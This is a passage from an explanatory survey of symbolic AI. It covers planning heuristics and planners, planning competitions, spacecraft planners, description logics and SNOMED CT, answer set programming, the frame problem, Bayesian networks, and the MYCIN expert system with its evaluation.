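So $h_{\max}$ is 3 and $h_{\text{add}}$ is 5, while the true cost is 4. The max heuristic is too low because the truck has to reach C *and* the package has to get into the truck, but it counts only one of these. The additive heuristic is too high because it counts the drive from A to B twice, once on the way to C and once for the loading. Since $h_{\max}$ never overestimates, A* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost plan with it, but not with $h_{\text{add}}$.

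The errors grow with the task. If 100 packages at B are all bound for C and the truck has room for everything, the plan needs two drives, 100 loadings and 100 unloadings. That makes 202 steps, which is also the value of $h^+$. But $h_{\max}$ is still 3, since no single package takes more steps to deliver than before, and $h_{\text{add}}$ is 500. The max heuristic would be nearly useless for telling a state with 90 deliveries left from one with 10.

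Even $h^+$ can miss the steps needed to restore a fact that an earlier action made false. Suppose the truck must also be back at A at the end. The real plan now takes six steps, because the truck has to drive back from C. In the relaxed task, the truck still counts as being at A after it drives away, so that part of the goal is already true and $h^+$ stays at 4. The lecture slides *Delete Relaxation Heuristics* (Torralba and Croitoru, 2018) give a similar example on a longer road, where $h^+$ is 5 and the true cost is 8. They also cover the Tower of Hanoi, where $h^+$ equals the number of discs. For 30 discs, $h^+$ is therefore 30, while the real solution takes over a billion moves.

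### The planners

Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP entered the first competition, in 1998, against three planners built on other ideas. Blackbox, for example, translated the question of whether a plan of a given length exists into a Boolean satisfiability problem. HSP used hill climbing, always moving to the neighbouring state with the lowest $h_{\text{add}}$. In the first round it solved 82 of 140 problems, while each of the others solved 63 or 64, though it often took longer or found longer plans. Hill climbing can get stuck, so HSP was not complete. Its successor, HSP2, switched to a version of A* that multiplies the heuristic by five.

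Hoffmann (2005), in *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works*, credits the vast progress of planners between 1998 and 2004 mainly to heuristics of this kind. His explanation is that in many standard test domains, $h^+$ hardly ever leads a search into a local minimum, where every neighbouring state looks worse. A worst-case theorem can't reflect this kind of structure.

FF (short for Fast-Forward), by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, changed both the heuristic and the search. Its heuristic extracts a plan for the relaxed task and counts the actions, instead of adding up costs. FF works backwards from the goal and picks an action to supply each missing fact, never picking the same action twice. This gives 4 for the single package and 202 for the 100 packages, because each drive counts once. The extracted plan isn't always a shortest one, so the heuristic isn't admissible. The search is a form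 of hill climbing. From each state, FF looks at states one step away, then two, and so on, until it finds one with a strictly lower heuristic value, then moves there. It first tries only actions that would be useful at the start of the relaxed plan. If hill climbing fails, FF starts again with a slower search that is complete.

Fast Downward, by Malte Helmert, first rewrites the task, replacing the three separate facts about the truck with one three-valued variable and representing the package with one four-valued variable. It then works out which variables depend on which. The truck can move on its own, but the package needs the truck. The original heuristic used these dependencies to estimate, step by step, how many actions it takes to move the package, including the truck journeys each step requires. It did not systematically ignore delete effects. Fast Downward has since become a toolkit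 for building many other planners.

LAMA, by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, is one of them. It combines the FF heuristic with a count of *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. On the way to C, the package must be in the truck, and the truck must be at B and later at C. The more landmarks remain, the further away the goal probably is. LAMA first looks for any plan as quickly as it can. It then repeats the search with less weight on the heuristic until time runs out. This makes each search slower but tends to produce a lower-cost plan.

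LAMA is a *satisficing* planner, which looks for a good plan but does not guarantee the best one. An *optimal* planner must return a lowest-cost plan, typically by running A* with an admissible heuristic. The competition scores the two kinds separately. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, explain that an optimal planner scored 1 for each task it solved optimally and 0 otherwise. A satisficing planner's score was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of its own plan, so a six-step plan would earn two-thirds of a point if the reference plan had four steps. A third track, called agile, scored planners only on speed.

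Finding optimal plans takes a lot of computation. Ragnarok, which won the optimal track in 2023, solved 77 tasks. A baseline that searched without a heuristic solved 50, outperforming half of the 22 entrants. This was partly because half of the entrants had poor support for a feature that one of the seven domains needed. Language models now rival planners at finding any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a decisive lead when the plan must be the shortest possible.

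*Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in satisficing planners well, because it ran 29 planners from competitions since 1998 on the same modern computers. Each planner had 30 minutes per task, on tasks from 42 domains. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 tasks. FF, from 2000, solved 537, and nothing beat it until the first version of LAMA in 2008. The original Fast Downward solved only 379. LAMA's 2011 version solved 781, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. These totals ignore plan quality, and there are some odd exceptions to the trend. On one domain from 2008, nearly every planner solved 20 tasks or fewer, while System R, a planner from 2000 written in Prolog, solved all 30.

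Planners have improved steadily, but not dramatically in recent years. When Taitler and colleagues ran the 2011 version of LAMA as a baseline in 2023, only three entrants beat it on plan quality, and none beat it in the agile track.

The International Planning Competition (2026) included tracks for *numeric planning*, which adds quantities such as fuel to the true-or-false facts. Its organisers kept the test domains secret until they ran the planners, so that nobody could tune a planner to them. Such tuning is a real risk, as Lequen and colleagues excluded a family of planners after finding that its 2008 entry relied on knowledge of particular domains. The first International Epistemic Planning Competition (2026) covered tasks in which an agent has to consider what other agents know and believe.

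### Hierarchies, time and chance

*Hierarchical task network* planning lets people who know a domain write down roughly how its plans should go. The planner starts from a large task, such as "deliver the package", and replaces it with smaller tasks using methods that a person has supplied. One method might be to get the truck to the package, load it, get the truck to the destination and unload. The planner continues until only actions remain. In one domain that Taitler and colleagues describe, the plan is a set of instructions for the pilot of an ultralight aircraft in an emergency. Methods can save a great deal of search, but they exclude any plan that their author didn't foresee. If the methods may leave the order of tasks open, no planner can be guaranteed to stop when there is no solution.

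*Temporal planning* gives actions a duration and lets them overlap. Two trucks can drive at once, and a crane may have to stay in position for as long as a loading lasts. The planner must then decide when each action starts as well as which actions to take. In a warehouse, the timetable also depends on whether the robots can move without colliding. FBK's *Two papers accepted at ICAPS 2026* outlines a system in which a scheduler proposes a timetable and a motion planner tests it, reporting conflicts back to the scheduler until the movements fit. (ICAPS is the main conference on planning.)

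When the effects of actions are uncertain, a fixed sequence may not be enough, and the planner has to say what to do in each state that might arise. The usual formal description is a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The lowest expected cost $V(s)$ of reaching the goal is 0 in a goal state, and everywhere else it satisfies

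$$V(s) = \min_{a} \Big[\, c(a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the action. Suppose that loading fails one time in five and leaves the package where it was. Once the package is in the truck at B, two certain steps remain, so $V = 2$ there. With the truck at B and the package still on the ground, $V = 1 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2\,V$, which gives 3.25. The drive from A adds 1, so the whole delivery takes 4.25 steps on average instead of 4.

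*Value iteration* solves such equations by starting from a guess and repeatedly putting the latest estimate into the right-hand side. From a guess of 0, the value for the truck at B goes to 2.6, then 3.12, then 3.224, and approaches 3.25. The result is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state. Reinforcement learning often uses the same equations, but the program has to try actions to discover the probabilities or to learn to act well without them. Here the planner is given the probabilities, so it can compute the policy before the truck moves.

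### Planners on spacecraft

Space missions suit planning unusually well. Engineers already have detailed descriptions of the spacecraft, and waiting for instructions from Earth is slow because a radio signal can take many minutes to arrive.

Controllers normally send a space probe a list of timed commands. In May 1999, NASA instead let a program called Remote Agent control the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of several days, giving it goals such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine. Remote Agent had three parts. A temporal planner used a domain model of the spacecraft to turn the goals into a plan. An executive carried out the plan and chose the detailed commands. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the components to identify faults and suggest repairs.

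On the second day of the experiment, Remote Agent stopped issuing commands because two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. This could happen only with particular timing, and it had never happened in ground tests. The planner and its domain model were not at fault. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found an error of the same kind elsewhere in the executive by using a program that systematically explores possible orders of events. Three days after the failure, the team ran a shorter scenario, in which Remote Agent also dealt with simulated faults such as a stuck thruster valve, and the experiment met all of its objectives.

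The scheduler that the Perseverance rover began using on Mars in 2023 has a narrower job. People on Earth still choose the rover's activities and give each one a priority, an estimated duration and constraints on when it can happen. The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority and puts each into a time slot where it fits, allowing for battery charge. It adds the necessary heating and decides when the rover's computer can sleep. Once it has placed an activity, it doesn't move it during that run to make room for another. It can therefore miss a timetable that a more thorough search would find, but it is quick enough for the rover's slow processor.

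Durations on Mars are hard to predict, so controllers using a fixed timetable have to leave generous margins, and the rover wastes time and energy whenever an activity ends early. The onboard scheduler can also run again, bringing later activities forward or letting the rover sleep. A simple scheduler that reacts to what has happened may well do better than an optimal timetable computed the day before from poor estimates.

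### Who writes the model

The standing objection to planning is that someone has to write the domain model, and the world then has to behave as the model predicts. Four IBM researchers largely conceded the first point in *When AI Plans Ahead*, published in The Gradient. They wrote that the science of solving a well-formulated problem is more advanced than the science of formulating one, which still relies heavily on human expertise.

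Writing the model also takes skill, even with a general solver, because two descriptions of the same problem can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve. In 2023, the competition's organisers supplied each domain both in its original form and in a version that a tool had rewritten without the more convenient features of PDDL. One domain was a logic puzzle whose goal required certain facts to be false. Taitler and colleagues report that very few planners could solve any of its tasks as originally written, but planners did much better once the tool had rewritten that goal.

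The 202-step plan for 100 packages assumes a truck of unlimited size, and a planner cannot detect that this is unrealistic. Someone could add capacity, fuel, opening hours and the chance of a breakdown to the description, but more detail generally makes planning harder. Numeric planning is undecidable in general, so no program can determine for every task whether a plan exists.

Planners' defenders have several replies. The IBM researchers stress that a planner needs no training data and can take on a new goal or a larger task without being retrained. People can also inspect a domain model for errors, and whoever finds the missing capacity can correct the model in a line or two. If the world differs from the model during execution, the system can observe the new state and replan, as the Perseverance scheduler does. Programs may also come to write more of the model themselves. The IBM researchers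 cite work that extracted parts of a planning problem from text, and work that learned action models from records of past actions or from images taken before and after an action.

These replies are convincing for a spacecraft or a warehouse, where people built the environment, know its rules and will use the model many times. They are much weaker for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. Replanning helps only if the model contains a plan that works, and a learned domain model can be wrong like any other learned model.

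## Knowledge representation and automated reasoning

Planners use domain models to choose actions, but often people only want to find out what a body of knowledge implies. A hospital may want a list of all its patients with heart disease, including those whose records mention only "pericarditis". *Knowledge representation* is the study of how to write knowledge down so that a program can draw such conclusions, and *automated reasoning* is the study of the programs that draw them.

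Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, compare two short programs that print the colours of things. One has a separate instruction for each thing, such as printing "It's white" for snow. The other has a list of facts, such as "snow is white", and a single general instruction for looking up a colour and printing it. Both print the same output, but only the program with the list has a *knowledge base*, a set of facts and rules from which an inference procedure draws conclusions. People can read each entry as a statement about the world, and changing an entry changes what the program prints. The entries needn't be true, and the list in this example includes a yellow sky.

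### Entailment

A knowledge base usually implies more than it contains. Suppose it contains the facts that a computer science department offers course 148 or course 149 or both, and that the department's only course with an odd number is 373. These facts imply that the department offers course 148. A knowledge base $KB$ *entails* a statement $\alpha$, written $KB \models \alpha$, if $\alpha$ is true in every possible situation where everything in $KB$ is true. A sound reasoner derives only entailed statements, and a complete one can derive all of them.

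The standard language for such statements is *first-order logic*, which has "and", "or" and "not" and can express claims about all things of a kind or about some unnamed one. No program can determine for every first-order statement whether a knowledge base entails it. If no proof exists, even a complete theorem prover may search forever. Without "all" and "some", the search always ends, but the problem is as hard as showing that a Boolean formula is unsatisfiable, because $KB$ entails $\alpha$ exactly when no situation makes $KB$ true and $\alpha$ false.

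How long a prover can acceptably run depends on the application. Levesque and Brachman point out that a mathematician with an open problem may be willing to let a prover run for months, but a robot that must determine whether it is raining before it goes out cannot wait that long. A time limit guarantees some answer, but "unknown" may then mean only that the prover ran out of time.

### Forward and backward chaining

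Reasoning is much easier if every statement is either a plain fact or a rule of the form "$h$ if $a_1$ and … and $a_m$". *Propositional Definite Clauses*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, works through the wiring of a house in this language. A shortened version needs three rules:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cable live} &\leftarrow \text{mains live} \land \text{breaker on}\\
\text{lamp live} &\leftarrow \text{cable live} \land \text{switch up}\\
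\text{lamp lit} &\leftarrow \text{lamp live} \land \text{bulb working}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the knowledge base also contains the facts that the mains is live, the breaker is on, the switch is up and the bulb is working. *Forward chaining* starts from the facts and applies any rule whose conditions all hold. It adds "cable live", then "lamp live", then "lamp lit", and stops when no rule adds anything new. *Backward chaining* starts from the question. To show that the lamp is lit, it must show that the lamp is live and the bulb is working. The knowledge base already contains the fact that the bulb is working. To show that the lamp is live, it must show that the cable is live and the switch is up. The switch position is a known fact, and the cable is live because the mains is live and the breaker is on, which are also known facts.

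Forward chaining uses each rule at most once, so with suitable indexing it runs in time linear in the size of the knowledge base. However, it derives every conclusion, including those irrelevant to the question. Backward chaining tries only rules relevant to the question, but it can loop forever if one rule derives $a$ from $b$ and another derives $b$ from $a$. It can also prove the same thing repeatedly. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a family of rules on which a simple backward chainer takes $2^k$ steps to fail on a chain of length $k$.

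If someone leaves out the fact about the breaker, both methods return "no" for the query "Is the lamp lit?" This means only that the conclusion doesn't follow from the given facts and rules, and the lamp may well be on.

### Expressiveness and tractability

Rules of this kind are fast because they cannot express much. For example, they cannot state that the department offers course 148 *or* 149. Levesque and Brachman argue that this trade-off between speed and expressiveness is typical. First-order logic is powerful mainly because it lets people leave details unspecified. They can record that Bill or George is Sue's parent without saying which. A reasoner then has to cover both cases, and 30 independent statements of this kind produce $2^{30}$ combinations, about a billion.

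An ordinary database is at the other extreme. To find out how many courses the department offers, a program counts the rows. The count is right only if the list is complete and different course codes stand for different courses, neither of which the rows record. The *closed-world assumption* is that anything not listed is false.

Between these extremes, a small change to a language can greatly affect how hard it is to reason with. Levesque and Brachman studied a language for describing kinds of things, such as "a person whose friends are all doctors". A program can determine whether one description covers another in time that grows with the square of their length. They then added a way to restrict a relation, which allowed descriptions such as "a person whose *male* friends are all doctors". The extended language has no word for "or" or "not", yet they showed how to translate formulas of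 propositional logic into its descriptions, so that comparing two descriptions shows whether one formula implies the other. A fast method for comparing descriptions would therefore also solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

They concluded that no language is best and that each takes a different position on the trade-off. Doyle and Patil objected in 1991 that languages restricted in this way leave out too much to be useful for general purposes, and that worst-case running time is a poor measure of usefulness. Both sides have since had some success. SAT solvers do very well on problems with terrible worst cases, as Doyle and Patil's argument would suggest, but the largest medical terminology in wide use relies on a deliberately weak language.

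### A description logic at work

That language belongs to the *description logics*, a family of languages for defining concepts and the relations between them. Most are fragments of first-order logic. People use them to write an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines the concepts of a subject. EL, one of the simplest, has "and" and "some", but no "or", "not" or "only".

Bienvenu, in *Ontologies & Description Logics*, gives an example about the pericardium, the sac around the heart. In the notation, $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that every $A$ is a $B$, $\sqcap$ means "and", and $\exists\text{loc}.X$ stands for anything located in some $X$:

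$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Pericarditis} &\sqsubseteq \text{Inflammation} \sqcap \exists\text{loc}.\text{Pericardium}\\
\text{Pericardium} &\sqsubseteq \text{Tissue} \sqcap \exists\text{partOf}.\text{Heart}\\
\text{Inflammation} &\sqsubseteq \text{Disease}\\
\text{Disease} \sqcap \exists\text{loc}.\exists\text{partOf}.\text{Heart} &\sqsubseteq \text{HeartDisease}
\end{aligned}
$$

None of these statements says that pericarditis is a heart disease. To derive it, a reasoner first breaks long statements into short ones, inventing names for the pieces. Here it needs the names HeartPart, for anything that is part of a heart, and InHeartPart, for anything located in a HeartPart. The last statement then becomes three:

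$$
\begin{aligned}
\exists\text{partOf}.\text{Heart} &\sqsubseteq \text{HeartPart}\\
\exists\text{loc}.\text{HeartPart} &\sqsubseteq \text{InHeartPart}\\
\text{Disease} \sqcap \text{InHeartPart} &\sqsubseteq \text{HeartDisease}
\end{aligned}
$$

From there, the derivation takes four steps:

| Step | New conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pericardium ⊑ HeartPart | The pericardium is part of the heart, and anything that is part of a heart is a HeartPart |
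| 2 | Pericarditis ⊑ InHeartPart | Pericarditis is located in the pericardium, which is a HeartPart by step 1 |
| 3 | Pericarditis ⊑ Disease | Pericarditis is an inflammation, and every inflammation is a disease |
| 4 | Pericarditis ⊑ HeartDisease | Pericarditis is a disease by step 3 and is in a HeartPart by step 2 |

This is forward chaining again, applied to concepts. Every conclusion has the form $A \sqsubseteq B$, where $A$ and $B$ are existing names, so $n$ names allow at most $n^2$ conclusions. The nine names here allow 81. Each step adds at least one conclusion and never removes any, and finding the next applicable step is quick, so the procedure takes polynomial time. Since EL has no "or", the procedure requires no guessing or separate cases. It is also complete. Bienvenu shows that if it stops without deriving $A \sqsubseteq B$, its results can be used to build a situation in which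 all the original statements hold and some $A$ is not a $B$.

EL can be extended to state that two concepts have nothing in common, or that a part of a part is itself a part, and reasoning still takes polynomial time. Adding "or", "not", counting ("at least two"), or the reverse of a relation (such as "has part" for "is part of") makes reasoning ExpTime-hard, which means that every method must take exponential time on some inputs. Surprisingly, replacing "some" with "only" also makes reasoning ExpTime-hard.

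### SNOMED CT and the web

SNOMED CT is an international terminology for health records that defines over 350,000 concepts. SNOMED International, the organisation behind it, reports in *Members* that it has 54 members and has issued more than 50,000 licences to individuals and organisations. Baader explains in *Description Logics* that the logic EL is expressive enough for the whole terminology. Editors therefore only have to define a disease, and a reasoner works out the broader categories it belongs to, a task called *classification*.

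A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to classify a large ontology. In *The Incredible ELK*, Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík estimated that testing every pair of about 300,000 concepts, at a millisecond per pair, would take over 2.8 years. Their reasoner, ELK, classified SNOMED CT in about five seconds on a four-core computer of the early 2010s. It derives conclusions directly instead of testing every pair, and only about 5 million of the roughly 90 billion pairs are related.

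The results are useful for searching records. SNOMED International's *Description Logic Over Terminology* describes a search for all disorders associated with a particular streptococcus. The search finds infections with the bacterium directly from the stored relationships. A hospital can add a rule that if $x$ is associated with $y$ and $y$ with $z$, then $x$ is associated with $z$. With this rule, the search also finds rheumatic fever, which can follow such an infection.

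To use these reasoners, people first translate SNOMED CT into OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard based on description logics. The current version, OWL 2, has several restricted *profiles*, one of which, OWL 2 EL, extends EL. OWL came out of the Semantic Web, a project of the early 2000s to publish web content in a form that programs could reason about. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) call the Semantic Web a forgotten wave of AI and note that the standard classification of computer science lists it under information systems.

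SNOMED CT now comes out monthly. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) added chromosome bands, which editors will use to define genetic disorders by location, much as the example above defines pericarditis. The National Library of Medicine (2026) lists the latest edition as November 2026.

OWL is less convenient for people than for programs. In *OntoVerbal*, Scott (2013) identifies unfamiliar notation and mental effort as drawbacks of description logic, and presents a tool that turns definitions into ordinary language.

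### Withdrawing a conclusion

Entailment is *monotonic*, meaning that adding statements to a knowledge base never removes a conclusion. This follows from the definition, because a new statement can only rule out situations in which the knowledge base is true, and a conclusion that held in all of them still holds in those that remain.

In everyday reasoning, people withdraw conclusions when they learn more. Someone who hears that Tacky is a bird will assume that Tacky flies, and will drop the assumption on learning that Tacky is a penguin. If a first-order knowledge base states that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly, then adding a penguin produces a contradiction, and a contradiction entails everything. Restricting the rule to birds that are not penguins, ostriches or injured avoids this, but then the rule doesn't apply to an ordinary bird until every exception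 has been ruled out. According to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, almost no interesting rule about everyday subjects holds without exception. For example, a doctor usually prescribes a certain drug for a certain illness, but not to a patient who is allergic to it.

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers developed several *non-monotonic* logics for rules with exceptions. The one with the most practical software today is *answer set programming*. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, dates it to the turn of the century. A demonstration page by Acosta-Guadarrama (2016), in *DLV on line!*, includes this program about birds, shown here with comments:

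```
bird(X) :- eagle(X).               % eagles are birds
bird(X) :- penguin(X).             % penguins are birds
-fly(X) :- penguin(X).             % penguins do not fly
fly(X)  :- bird(X), not -fly(X).   % other birds fly by default
eagle(eddie).
penguin(tacky).
```

The program uses two kinds of negation. The minus sign means that a statement is false, whereas `not` means only that the statement can't be derived from the program. The solver concludes that Eddie flies because it can't derive that he doesn't. It would conclude the same about Tacky if the last line were `bird(tacky)`, but the actual line, `penguin(tacky)`, lets it derive `-fly(tacky)`, which blocks the default.

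Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz gave such programs a precise meaning in 1988. To test whether a set of conclusions is an *answer set*, one deletes every rule with a condition "`not` $p$" where $p$ is in the set, and then the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The set passes if forward chaining on what is left produces exactly that set. For Tacky, the set "penguin, bird, doesn't fly" passes, because the default rule for Tacky is deleted and the remaining rules produce the same three conclusions. The set "penguin, bird, flies" fails, because the rule about penguins still produces "doesn't fly".

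A program can have several answer sets or none. If one rule derives $p$ unless $q$ and another derives $q$ unless $p$, there is one answer set with $p$ and one with $q$. Programmers use this to describe search problems, so that each answer set is a solution, such as a valid exam timetable. Clingo, a widely used solver, replaces the variables with constants and then searches for answer sets using clause learning much like a SAT solver's.

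### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the *frame problem*, which is that a logical description of an action has to cover everything that stays the same as well as what changes. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The delivery problem with ten towns, ten packages and one truck has 120 facts. If a road connects every pair of towns, there are 290 actions: 90 drives, 100 loadings and 100 unloadings. Each action changes two facts, which leaves more than 34,000 pairs of an action and a fact it doesn't affect. Rules with variables can cover many pairs at once, but the number of rules still grows with the number of action types times the number of fact types.

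STRIPS keeps every fact that an action doesn't delete. This rule works well if a state is just a list of facts, but it puts part of the meaning into the program instead of the logic.

Raymond Reiter's solution, from 1991, stays within ordinary logic. It has one statement for each kind of fact, giving everything that can make it true or false. For the truck, with $s$ for the situation before action $a$,

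$$
\text{at } B \text{ after } a \;\leftrightarrow\; a \text{ drives to } B \;\lor\; (\text{at } B \text{ in } s \,\land\, a \text{ does not drive away from } B)
$$

Loading a package leaves the truck where it is, because loading is neither a drive to B nor a drive away from it. The author of the domain model must know every action that can affect a fact, and adding a new kind of action may mean revising several of these statements.

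One can also make persistence a default, so that a fact remains true unless there is reason to think otherwise. In answer set programming this takes one rule for all facts that hold, and a matching one for those that don't:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not -holds(F,T+1).
```

Early versions of this idea failed on an example from Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, who later led the design of PDDL. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. Some non-monotonic logics selected the explanations with the fewest changes. This allowed the expected story, in which Fred dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded without cause during the wait and Fred lives, since each breaks persistence once. The rule above excludes the second story because a fact can stop holding only if another rule supports its being false, and no rule unloads the gun.

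These methods solve the frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes stated it, provided the actions and their effects are already listed. Someone or something else must still work out those effects, such as the fact that when a robot carries a tray, the cups on it move too.

### Bayesian networks

Defaults allow exceptions but don't measure how likely they are. A *Bayesian network* represents uncertain knowledge as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of a complete situation is the product of the matching entries:

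$$
P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)\big)
$$

A full joint probability table for thirty true-or-false variables has over a billion entries. A Bayesian network can represent the same distribution with at most 240 probabilities if no variable has more than three parents.

Suppose a car has a flat battery 2% of the time and, independently, an empty tank 5% of the time. It fails to start exactly when at least one of these is true. The headlights fail 90% of the time with a flat battery and 1% of the time without one. If the car doesn't start, which has a probability of $1 - 0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.069$, the probability of an empty tank rises to $0.05 / 0.069$, or about 72%. If the headlights don't work either, the probability of a flat battery rises from 29% to 97%, and that of an empty tank falls to about 8%. Updating the network has in effect withdrawn the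 conclusion that the tank was probably empty, even though the headlights don't depend on petrol.

Bayesian networks belong to both symbolic AI and machine learning. A mechanic could draw the arrows and estimate the probabilities, which makes the network a domain model. A program could instead calculate the probabilities from repair records, and even choose the arrows by searching for a reasonably simple graph that fits the records well. The network is then a learned model. Often experts draw the arrows and a program calculates the probabilities from data. The same solver answers questions in every case, and a finished network does not show how it was built.

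These models are also an established technology. A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) names medicine and robotics among their uses, and lists them with SAT, SMT and constraint solvers as important in critical applications. Computing exact probabilities with them is NP-hard in general, so programs often approximate the probabilities.

### Brittleness, common sense and meaning

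Critics of symbolic AI have long called its knowledge bases brittle, since a system that works well on the cases its developers had in mind can fail absurdly on the next one. For example, inflammation of part of the heart is a heart disease, but similar reasoning about parts once led to the conclusion in the medical terminology SNOMED CT that amputating a finger is a kind of amputating a hand. In 2008, Baader and Boontawee Suntisrivaraporn traced this conclusion to the statements responsible, using a program that finds the smallest sets of statements from which a conclusion follows. Editors can then correct those statements, which is an advantage over a learned model. But somebody first has to notice the error, because a reasoner can detect contradictions by itself but not false conclusions that are consistent with the rest of the knowledge base.

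A related complaint is that people rely on a vast number of everyday facts that nobody bothers to write down, such as that a cup moves with its tray. Defaults make each fact easier to state but don't reduce the number of facts. Researchers on the Cyc project have spent decades entering such facts by hand. Some applications, such as a medical terminology or an access policy, don't need common sense, but settling for these gives up the larger ambition of knowledge representation. Language models have learned many everyday facts from text and can supply missing ones, though without a guarantee that they are correct. In AAAI's survey, only 37% of those who answered the questions on reasoning listed guaranteed correctness as a requirement for it.

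The most philosophical objection is that the symbols mean nothing to the computer. John Searle made a well-known version of this argument in 1980, and Stevan Harnad made another in 1990. Poole and Mackworth accept the premise, writing that the computer "does not know the meaning of these names". If someone replaced "Pericarditis" and "Heart" throughout the ontology with random strings, the reasoner would go through the same four steps.

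A valid derivation holds whatever its symbols stand for. This is a strength for deduction, because a medical program can draw valid conclusions without understanding medicine. Doctors supply the meaning when they enter a diagnosis and read the result. A household robot has no one to do this for it, so it needs another way to connect the symbol "cup" to a camera image. Current robots usually use a learned model.

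## Knowledge engineering and expert systems

The error about finger amputations in SNOMED CT came from statements people had entered. *Knowledge engineering* is the work of obtaining, structuring, encoding and maintaining knowledge for a computer system. Knowledge representation provides the language for writing that knowledge down. A good language makes the work easier, but the engineer still has to find out what the experts know, whether they agree, and what has changed.

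The term *knowledge engineering* probably comes from the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book by the team behind the medical program MYCIN. In the mid-1960s, Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started DENDRAL, a program that used a great deal of specialised chemistry to work out the structure of an unknown organic compound from data about its fragments. Feigenbaum drew a general lesson from DENDRAL, the *knowledge principle*, that a program's competence depends mainly on the subject knowledge people put into it and much less on its method of reasoning.

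An *expert system* is a program built on this principle to solve problems that normally take a specialist. Its two main parts are a knowledge base and an *inference engine*, which draws conclusions from the knowledge base. Because the parts are separate, developers can replace the knowledge base with one on another subject and keep the same engine. MYCIN's developers removed its knowledge base to create EMYCIN, an empty system of the kind called a *shell*, which people then filled with knowledge about lung tests, structural engineering and tax.

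### A rule in MYCIN

MYCIN advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which drugs to give. It had about 500 rules by the end, and William van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes how it used them. The program chained backwards from the question of what to treat, and when no rule could supply a fact it needed, it asked the doctor. The doctor could type WHY in reply to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply.

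Under one rule, a bacterium that is Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow in air belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, with a *certainty factor* of 0.8. Certainty factors range from −1 for a disproved hypothesis to 1 for a certain one.

The facts about a patient have certainty factors too. In an example from Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape is fairly certain (0.8) and growth in air is less so (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

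$$0.8 \times \min(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) = 0.48$$

If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.3, MYCIN combines the two positive values $x$ and $y$ as

$$x + y(1 - x) = 0.48 + 0.3 \times 0.52 = 0.636$$

A condition with a factor of 0.2 or less counts as unmet, which saves the doctor from answering questions about very weak leads.

The arithmetic can overstate the evidence, because ten rules with a factor of 0.1 each combine to give 0.65 even if all ten rest on much the same observation. The factors also aren't probabilities, since a single number can combine how likely something is with how bad it would be to miss it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, explains that one rule gives extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in burn patients partly because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics.

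In practice, MYCIN's treatment recommendations depended little on the exact values of the certainty factors in its rules. In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper ran ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to increasingly coarse scales. The recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases with steps of 0.2, and changed in three when they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1. One drug often works against several bacteria, so MYCIN could get the list of likely bacteria slightly wrong and still recommend the same treatment, whereas a program that had to identify a single bacterium would have had less room for error.

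### The meningitis evaluation

The MYCIN team had already run two evaluations, in which specialists approved of about 75% of the program's advice. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, this seemed low, but nobody knew how often specialists would approve of one another's advice. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter for that reason.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists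 then rated all of them without knowing who had written each one or that a program was involved.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases with a treatable cause left uncovered (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
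| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

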